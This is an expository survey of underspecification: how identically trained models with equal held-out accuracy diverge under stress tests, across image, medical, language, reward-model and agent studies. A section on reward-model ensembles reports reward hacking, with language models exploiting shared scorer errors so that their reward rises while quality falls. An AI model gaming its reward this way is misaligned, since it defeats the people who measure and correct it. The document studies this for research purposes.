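D'Amour and colleagues took an existing training pipeline and ran it many times, changing only a detail its developers would have considered unimportant, usually the random seed. They confirmed that the networks had nearly equal held-out accuracy, ran stress tests on each, and compared the results.

A spread in the stress-test results could have several causes, so the team made three checks. They compared its size with the spread in held-out accuracy, or with the differences between other kinds of model. They calculated how well a network's rank on held-out cases predicted its rank on the stress test, since a strong link would mean that the networks were not equally good and that a developer could pick the one that scored best on held-out cases. They also looked for systematic differences between the networks, because equally good networks can score differently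 by chance on a small test.

Suppose that of ten training runs at the first clinic, six learn the fever rule and four learn the cough rule. All ten score 100% on held-out patients. At the second clinic, where only fever matters, the six still score 100%, but the four score 70%. No one could have predicted this 30-point gap from the held-out scores. The four runs make all their errors on patients with exactly one symptom.

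The team thought their results understated the problem, because developers make many choices besides the seed, such as how fast the weights change during training.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

The experiments used three types of stress test.

| Type | What the tester does | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Scores groups of ordinary test cases separately | Compare accuracy for children and adults |
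| Shifted | Scores the model on altered cases or cases from a new source | Use the second clinic's patients |
| Contrastive | Changes one detail of a case and compares the answers | Delete the cough from a record that lists both symptoms |

A shifted test gives an average score, which may not reveal why a model fails. A contrastive test changes a specific detail and checks whether the model's answer changes. If only fever matters, deleting the cough from a patient's symptoms should not change the answer, so a model whose answer changes must be using the cough. The tester doesn't need the right answer for each patient, but has to know which details should not matter.

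### Fifty image classifiers

The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Each copy used a different seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT (Big Transfer), a larger network that was then among the best. All 30 started from the same network, which had already been trained on a much larger image collection, and were then fine-tuned, or trained further, on ImageNet.

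One stress test, ImageNet-C, contains ImageNet photographs with five levels of artificial damage, and the results here are for the highest level. Another, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the networks' average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between networks in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
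|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Every test lowered the average score, but underspecification again shows in how much scores differ between identically trained networks. If the scores follow a bell-shaped curve, the best and worst of 50 ResNets would typically differ by about 11 points on pixelated images and half a point on ordinary ones. BiT scored much higher on every test, but the spread of its scores on images with altered contrast was more than twice ResNet's.

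The team found no clear correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and on damaged ones, or between accuracy on different kinds of damage. With only 50 networks, though, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance. For BiT, the rank correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and on ObjectNet was 0.47, so choosing the network that scored highest on ordinary images would have had some success on ObjectNet.

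Pairs of ResNets gave different answers for 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images, while pairs of BiT networks did so for 6.4% and 25.3%. Less accurate models have more room to disagree, and the ResNets' disagreement rate rose only slightly faster than their error rate, from 0.66 times the error rate on ImageNet to 0.69 times on ObjectNet. The difference in categories also accounts for some of the increase. On ImageNet photographs from the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares, the ResNets already disagreed on 24.5% of images and the BiT networks on 9.4%.

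A better test is whether some networks are consistently more accurate than others. The team calculated how much the accuracies would vary if the errors were distributed among the networks at random. Chance could easily explain the spread on ImageNet (p = 0.203 for ResNet and 0.474 for BiT) but not on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 and below 0.001). The networks were therefore about equally good on the original kind of photograph, but some were slightly better than others on the new kind.

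### An unfamiliar camera and different skin types

The first medical system looks for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. Its developers intended it for places with too few eye doctors, where clinics may use different cameras. The team fine-tuned ten copies on photographs from the United States and India, varying only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. They tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

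The measure of performance was AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. AUC varied more between the ten networks on images from the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was likely because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. A test that allowed for this still found a difference in variation (p = 0.007).

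The team also compared the risk estimates of two of the networks with how often patients actually had the disease. The two networks over- and underestimated risk in nearly the same pattern on each of the four familiar cameras, but in clearly different patterns on the new one. A clinic that referred everyone above a fixed estimated risk to a specialist might therefore refer a different number of patients depending on the seed.

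The second system identifies skin conditions from photographs. The team again trained ten copies and scored them separately by skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Accuracy seemed to vary more between copies on some skin types than it did overall, so the team checked whether it would vary as much on random groups of the same size.

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
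| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and this is weak evidence because four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time even if there were no real effects. The team called these results exploratory.

### A hundred copies of BERT

Researchers had already run similar experiments on language models. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers fine-tuned for many tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

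All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples, and pairs of networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 examples, all the networks got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

The stress test, HANS, checks whether a model relies on shortcuts that work on most of the training data. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on sentence pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

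| Difficulty | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The first four rows are good evidence of underspecification, since some networks relied on the shortcut much less than others with the same held-out accuracy. All 100 networks failed on passive sentences, accepting, for example, that "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". Another hundred runs would probably not have produced a network that handled passives well, so the developer would have had to change the training data or the model.

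McCoy and colleagues suggested that many solutions could do equally well on the held-out examples, and that the seed determined which one training found. They recommended a stronger inductive bias or training data that covered more kinds of sentence. Later work supports part of this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of these networks that used grammar and another that treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. It cites a 2022 finding by Juneja and others that the two groups occupy separate low-error regions in the space of possible weights. The networks thus seem to have reached two kinds of solution, much like the distinct minima in Breiman's small network.

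D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to BERT's original training. They trained a larger version from scratch with five different seeds and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times. On the same task, the 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. The networks' stress-test results depended on the seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning, so a developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model may inherit a weakness that fine-tuning with new seeds would not reveal. Held-out accuracy barely correlated with performance on HANS (a rank correlation of 0.07), but it correlated more strongly with performance on sentences with spelling mistakes (about 0.4).

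### BERT and gender stereotypes

The team used the same five pretrained models to study stereotypes. They fine-tuned each one 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. For each profession, they then compared two scores:

gap = similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

A network that treats doctors as equally likely to be men or women should have a gap near zero. For each network, the team calculated the correlation between the gaps for different professions and the percentage of women in those professions in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, even though the networks did about equally well on the ordinary task, where their scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings.

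On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier comparison of different types of system had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of system.

Accuracy was only weakly correlated with how closely a network followed the employment figures (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08 for the two tasks), so a developer could have chosen a network with a weaker stereotype without losing much accuracy. How closely a network follows the figures doesn't measure the size of its gaps, however. A network with tiny gaps could match the figures closely but would rarely make a biased decision.

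The team also analysed how 20 networks fine-tuned from one of the pretrained models differed in their similarity scores. The main pattern, which accounted for 22% of the variation, was related to stereotypes. Networks at one extreme, but not the other, gave low similarity scores when a sentence about a man was paired with one about a nurse or receptionist, or a sentence about a woman with one about a mechanic or carpenter.

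Such differences can make a ranking of models misleading. On StereoSet, a test of stereotypes in pretrained models, the overall scores of the five copies of BERT differed by up to 3.35 points. This was more than the gap between first and sixth place on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though the models there differed in size, design and training data.

The team used 20 different seeds to train 20 versions of word2vec, an older program that represents each word as a list of numbers. All 20 had strong stereotyped associations between gender and other words. But for several tests of racial associations, the seed determined whether the result was statistically significant.

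### Time of day and kidney injury

The last system, which Tomašev and others had published in 2019, predicts acute kidney injury, a common complication in hospital patients, up to 48 hours ahead. For the 2020 paper, the team trained 15 versions on the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent network, which process a patient's record in time order.

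Doctors diagnose this injury by measuring creatinine in the blood. Hospitals often do this in a routine set of tests early in the morning, and take extra samples later from patients who need closer watching. In these records, the injury was about equally common at all times of day, but its rate was 9.2% among creatinine samples taken in the evening and 6.2% among those taken between midnight and 6 a.m. The time of a sample therefore helps predict the injury, but it may stop helping if the hospital changes its routine.

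For the stress test, the team shifted the times in each patient's record by a fixed number of hours, so that a morning sample might appear to come from the afternoon. They then removed most of the blood tests that doctors don't need for diagnosing kidney injury. They scored each network on how many injuries it caught and how many false alarms it raised. For predictions made between midnight and 6 a.m., the best and worst networks were 1.2 points apart on the original records, 1.6 after the time shift and 2.0 after both changes. The seed explains only some of this gap, because one type of network outperformed another under all three conditions.

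The effect of the seed is clearer in individual decisions. The table compares two networks of the same type that differ only in the seed. It shows what happened when early-morning samples appeared to come from the afternoon and had fewer accompanying tests.

| Change in decision | Network 1 | Network 2 | Same samples in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning disappeared | 1,400 | 1,206 | 423 |
| Warning appeared | 394 | 764 | 103 |

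These changes affected only about 0.5 to 0.6% of the roughly 333,000 early-morning samples. Most affected different samples in the two networks, so a hospital that tested one network would learn little about which patients the other might miss. Some changes in predicted risk may also be reasonable, because kidney function varies during the day and the tests the team removed contain medical information.

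The team then trained a network without the time of day as an input. It scored 36.8, slightly better than the others, which scored between 34.6 and 36.6. A small additional component could still work out the time of day from the network's internal values with 85% accuracy, presumably because the pattern of tests revealed it.

### How much of the variation is noise

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argued that people give too much weight to differences between training runs. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

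Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves to test whether the highest-scoring networks were really better. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Picking the best of many seeds would therefore have helped very little.

He explained this by treating each test image as a biased coin. Suppose a share εᵢ of all runs gets image i wrong. If errors on different images are independent, the variance in accuracy over n images is

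variance from luck = Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) / n²

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the CIFAR-10 networks, and the observed figure was 0.149. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance leaves real differences in quality with a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points.

Networks of equal quality can still give different answers. In longer training runs, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Keeping the seed the same and changing one starting weight by 0.1% produced almost as much disagreement (5.14%). Jordan's argument shows that the total number of errors is stable, but the errors fall on different images, so predictive multiplicity remains.

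He also found that chance could not explain the variation under distribution shift. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the real differences in their accuracy on several sets of images.

| Test images | Standard deviation after removing luck |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, collected in nearly the same way | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

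Given the last figure, a group of 50 networks will typically include two that differ by more than a point on sketches. The effect is real but small, and a developer might reasonably ignore it.

By the same reasoning, luck could produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points on the ImageNet-C test, which uses 50,000 images. The observed standard deviation for pixelated images was 2.4 points, more than ten times that limit. For altered brightness it was 0.3 points, so much of that variation could be luck. McCoy's range from 0% to 66% is far too wide to be noise. Jordan's warning applies most to the medical tests, which had few images and only ten networks each.

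The one exception on ordinary test sets came when Jordan fine-tuned the large version of BERT on a small data set of paraphrases. Those networks really differed in quality, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A developer therefore has to check that networks perform equally well on an ordinary test set before treating their stress-test results as evidence of underspecification.

### When accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it

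*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) raises a different objection. The team trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary test cases with its accuracy after a shift in the data. For many shifts, the rescaled accuracies lay close to a single line when plotted against each other. Among 219 ImageNet models, accuracy on ImageNet explained 99.6% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Satellite photographs from later years gave a similar result.

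They offered a simple mathematical model of why this might happen. It considers linear classifiers and a shift whose direction is unrelated to any particular classifier. With many input variables, the relationship is approximately

z(accuracy after) = k × z(accuracy before)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and k depends on the shift. If k is 0.7, the shift lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to about 82%, or from 95% to about 88%. Two classifiers with equal accuracy before the shift therefore have nearly equal accuracy after it. The formula fails if someone uses a classifier's weights to choose the shift, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their random networks.

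Such a trend means that developers who improve ordinary accuracy should also improve accuracy after the shift. But it comes from comparing models of very different quality, while underspecification concerns models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy. If accuracies range from 40% to 90%, a few models can lie a point or two off the line without making the overall trend look weak. Even the precise version that Miller and colleagues conjecture for some shifts allows each model to be one point off, so two models with equal ordinary accuracy could differ by two points after the shift.

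The trend also concerns total accuracy, so two BERT networks could remain equally accurate on new sentences while one relied much more on gender stereotypes. Contrastive tests would still be needed to detect the difference.

Other shifts had no clear trend. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in images of breast tissue and are tested on images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with about 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, so the choice of model mattered as well as the seed. Randomly altering the training images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

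Ordinary accuracy was also a poor predictor of accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images when the noise varied independently from pixel to pixel, explaining 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real photographs. A developer can therefore rely on ordinary accuracy for some shifts, but needs test cases from a similar shift to know which ones.

### Averaging, selecting and forcing models to differ

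Averaging the networks' predictions worked well on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the stress tests, the team often had to average more networks to beat the best single ResNet. On pixelated images, even averaging all 50 did not beat it.

D'Amour and colleagues preferred to choose a network that met extra requirements. To choose one that handles pixelated images, a developer needs some pixelated images with known answers. The method also requires at least one of the networks to be good enough. None of McCoy's 100 networks, for example, could handle passive sentences.

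Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, looked for a way to find alternatives that a change of seed would miss. They trained several networks together and penalised them for using the same features. For each case, they calculated a network's gradient, a list of how much its output would change if each input changed slightly. For two networks with gradients g₁ and g₂, the penalty is

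penalty = cos²(angle between g₁ and g₂)

At the clinic, a score that depends only on fever has the gradient (1, 0), and one that depends only on cough has the gradient (0, 1). These gradients are at right angles, so the penalty is 0. A score that adds fever and cough has the gradient (1, 1), and comparing it with the fever score gives a penalty of 0.5. Training for both high accuracy and a low penalty favours accurate models that use different symptoms.

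This penalty alone can produce differences that don't matter. Two image classifiers could respond to different single-pixel changes that never occur in real photographs, and still give the same answer for every real photograph. Teney and colleagues added a second penalty to keep the gradients close to how real images vary. They used unlabeled images to learn this variation, preferably including images of the kind the network would be used on. The first clinic's records wouldn't help, because fever and cough always change together in them. Records from the second clinic would show that the symptoms can occur separately, even if nobody had recorded which patients needed treatment.

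They tried the method on artificial collages, the Camelyon17 tissue images and questions about photographs. For the photographs, they obtained three models that gave the same answers to most of the training and held-out questions but relied on different parts of the image. They also combined features from several models into one model, which they report was more accurate on shifted data than models trained the ordinary way.

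Teney and colleagues measure underspecification by the number of different models that training can produce in this way. They distinguish underspecification from the Rashomon effect, which also covers models that never disagree on shifted cases. Their method doesn't identify the right model, so the developer needs knowledge of the field or some shifted cases with known answers to choose it.

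## Reward models and agents trained alike (2023 to 2026)

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train it on human comparisons of pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the language model further. This further training changes the language model's answers, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike the text it was trained on. This distribution shift tends to grow as training continues.

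Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether equally accurate reward models still agree after this shift. Three of them, Eisenstein, D'Amour and Heller, had worked on the 2020 study of underspecification, and they took the concept from it.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model r takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number. Training adjusts r until differences in score match people's choices:

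chance that people prefer y₂ to y₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)

If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 3 makes it 95%.

Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt affects their comparison, so adding 10 to every score for that prompt changes nothing. Two reward models can therefore give different scores and still agree on every pair, just as two decision trees can apply the same tests in a different order and make the same predictions. But the median of five models' scores means little if each model has its own zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

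They used the scores in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the program changes the language model's weights to maximise

average score − λ × distance from the original model

A larger λ keeps the language model closer to its starting point.

### Equal accuracy, different favourites

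The team trained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts and replies from a chat assistant, and for these the team trained on comparisons. The third was to judge whether a summary agrees with its source, and for this they used labels on single examples. The table gives average held-out accuracy, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

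| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant's replies | Agreement with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 66.7% (0.7) | 86.7% (0.9) |
| 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 68.5% (0.4) | 88.3% (1.2) |
| 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 69.2% (0.6) | 91.3% (0.5) |

The models were about equally accurate, but these figures don't measure how often two of them agreed on a held-out comparison. Two models that are each right 71.4% of the time could disagree on up to 57% of comparisons.

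A reward model's accuracy also does not fully predict how well it trains a language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave good and bad answers nearly the same score. Language models trained with it did worse than those trained with less accurate reward models.

Eisenstein and colleagues found clear differences when reward models were used to select the best of 16 summaries or replies. Two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different candidates more than half the time, at every size. This alone doesn't show that either selection was bad, since several of the 16 may have been about equally good. But each reward model also scored its own top candidates higher than the other reward models did. Reward models from different pretraining runs scored them much lower, and the gap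 did not disappear in the larger models.

At intervals during reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the team had pairs of reward models rank five of the language model's summaries of each post. The paired models' rankings grew less alike as training continued, especially when λ was small, and pairs with different pretraining seeds agreed least.

### What averaging removes

Choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and each follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The best of 16 answers then has an average score of 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. A second reward model with unrelated errors would give the same answer 1.25 on average. If the two models shared half of their error variance, the second would give it about 1.9, still above its true quality of 1.25.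 Reward models from the same pretraining run overrated the answers that the others scored highest in this way.

Averaging the scores of n reward models reduces only the errors they don't share:

error variance of the average = shared variance + separate variance / n

The next table applies this to invented figures. The last column is the average true quality of the answer each scorer picks from 16.

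| Scorer | Shared variance | Separate variance | Error variance of the average | Quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | – | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Five models, same pretraining | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Five models, different pretraining | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.51 |
| A scorer without errors | – | – | 0 | 1.77 |

Adding more models to the third row could never bring the error variance below 0.2.

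A new fine-tuning seed leaves in place whatever the network learned in pretraining. A new pretraining seed changes the starting weights and the sample of training text, so the resulting models share fewer errors. The experiments fit this explanation. For Reddit posts, the summary chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat one from the original language model 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles of five such models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for ensembles of five with different pretraining seeds.

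A larger reward model judged these contests. It was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller models, so it might have shared some of their errors. The team therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on the comparisons. The ensembles also beat single reward models under PaLM 2's ratings, but for the assistant's replies the two types of ensemble did not differ significantly in best-of-32 selection.

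During reinforcement learning, the larger judge's scores sometimes fell while the training objective was still improving. This is reward hacking, in which a language model gains reward by exploiting the scorer's errors. It was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds.

### Errors that every member shared

The ensembles did not prevent all reward hacking. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies were in list form. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 50% for three of the five reward models and for their average. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. Training for agreement with the source produced short summaries with fewer numbers.

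Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) had been more optimistic about ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a simulation in which a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and looked for specific faults in the answers.

In one method, Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the five scores from their average to penalise answers on which the reward models disagreed. If all five overrate a long summary by the same amount, the penalty does not correct the error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement within an ensemble gives no information about an error common to all its members. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models share a bias, training a language model against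 a growing ensemble leads to the model that the bias favours.

Using language models from different developers may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it when four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families assigned high confidence to its solutions. The trained model's accuracy rose and then fell, while its average reward kept rising. But one of the four evaluators was the model being trained, which made the panel less independent.

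### The same comparisons on different base models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, varied the base model, the language model from which a reward model starts, instead of the seed. They had reward models score one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had tested two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to "Freedom".

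Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than those built on Gemma did. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models themselves. They then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during about the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models built on a third family, Qwen, differed from both.

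This difference is more systematic than one caused by a random seed because it recurs across versions and sizes of the same model family, so a developer can anticipate it when choosing a base model. However, one-word answers are a narrow test, and the difference might be smaller in ordinary replies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related but slight bias of reward models towards text written by their own base model.

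### A hundred copies of a taxi driver

In a task with many steps, one different decision can put an agent in a situation that another agent never meets. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied this in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, using a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. Each state consists of ten numbers, including the taxi's position, its fuel and the jobs done so far. The agent has six possible actions: moving in one of four directions, picking up a passenger and dropping one off.

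The researchers used Storm, a program that analyses such systems exactly, to find the best action in every state for completing five jobs. They then trained 100 neural networks to copy these actions, changing only the random seed. After the first job, passengers appear at random places with random destinations, so two networks could behave alike in many trial runs and still differ in a rare case.

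To rule this out, a verification program mapped everything each network could do in the task. Starting from the initial state, it looked up the network's action and recorded each possible next state and its probability. It repeated this for each new state until none remained. Two networks with identical maps behave identically wherever the passengers appear. Storm could also use the map to calculate the exact probability of completing five jobs.

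The 100 networks produced ten different maps. On the most common map, shared by 82 networks, the taxi always finished five jobs. The other 18 networks failed at least some of the time. For each of the 82, the researchers ranked the ten inputs by how strongly a small change in each would affect the network's output. Some networks were more sensitive to fuel than to the taxi's position, and others were less sensitive to it.

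The researchers then gave longer tasks to five of the 82 networks with different rankings. The table shows the probability of finishing every job.

| Driver | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Network 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Network 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
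| Average of the five | 100% | 87.5% | 42.3% | 4.6% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The longer tasks include states missing from the five-job map, such as one with five jobs done and a sixth passenger waiting, so the map doesn't limit how the networks may differ there. Someone who had tested the networks only on five jobs would have done better at seven jobs by using the vote than by picking a network at random. At eight jobs the vote always failed, while network 2 sometimes succeeded.

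Gross and colleagues also considered a driver that may take any action chosen by at least one of the five networks. Storm found a way to finish even ten jobs with certainty using only these actions. This is a best case, because Storm was given the new task in full and could select the right network's action in each state. The practical benefit was a smaller search, of 6,209 states instead of 72,064.

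Their definition of the Rashomon effect is stricter than Breiman's, because it requires identical behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that the different input rankings caused the later failures, since it has no comparison group of networks with the same ranking. It covers one small task, and exact maps of this kind quickly become impractical as the number of states grows.

### New seeds for larger language models

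For larger language models, researchers usually have to compare a few training runs on a fixed set of questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT, on 13 tasks, using five random seeds for each. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the five copies were about equally accurate, averaging 85.1%, but pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 5.2% of the questions. On a much smaller data set, pairs disagreed on an average of 32.4%, although those copies also differed considerably in accuracy.

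*Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Model Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in language models that classify records from tables. Measuring ambiguity as Marx and colleagues did would require fine-tuning a large model many times. The paper instead estimates how stable a prediction is from a single model, by checking the model's answers for similar inputs.

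In experiments from 2026, the effect of the seed depended on the measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the data sets or training recipes tested. By the paper's estimate, a reliable test of its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would need about 11 runs of each version. All three copies always reasoned in Greek, but the share of replies without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

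*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch with three random seeds. The average test scores were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, but scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. A change to the training method seemed to harm grammar with one seed and help it with another.

The clearest evidence on scale comes from smaller models. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size developed similarly, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that five runs of each size gave to the next word. Early on, the runs all learned which words are common and became more alike. They then diverged as they began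 to use context, though each was still improving. Later the larger models grew more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different as they had begun. The runs disagreed most on rare words.

This suggests that larger models trained on the same text make more similar predictions, but 410 million parameters is small by current standards. The reward models in Eisenstein's study still diverged at 3 billion parameters, and Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma generally grew with model size.

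### Separately built models that make the same mistakes

Other researchers worry that language models are too similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using multiple-choice questions and ratings of job applicants. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

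These shared errors can mislead anyone who uses one model to check another, because the checker marks a wrong answer as correct if it chose the same one. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. They also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms ranked people independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure mistaken rejections.

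*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, even ideal forecasters would have correlated errors. For example, three people who correctly give a coin a 50% chance of heads all have the same error on every toss. So the correlation alone doesn't show how much the models share faulty reasoning.

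*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a similar problem for multiple-choice tests. Suppose half the questions are easy and two models always get them right. On the hard half, each model is right 50% of the time, independently of the other. Both are 75% accurate overall. A calculation that ignores difficulty would predict that they are right or wrong together on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the questions. The true figure is 75% (all of the easy questions and half of the hard ones), so the models seem to have something in common beyond their accuracy.

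When Jo and colleagues allowed for how hard each question was, much of the apparent excess agreement in Kim's data disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same weakness, the questions it affects will look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models hardly seemed correlated with each other, but the correlation between them appeared once models from other companies were added. The data therefore can't show how much of the agreement comes from hard questions and how much from similar models.

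*Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested for both problems in 50 language models on six prediction tasks. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Rewording the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions.

Two models can share many errors and still treat many people differently. Suppose each gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, including 140 that both get wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share only about 40. Yet in 120 cases one model is right and the other is wrong, so the result for those people depends on which model the developer chose. Switching models wouldn't correct the result for the 140 people whom both get wrong.

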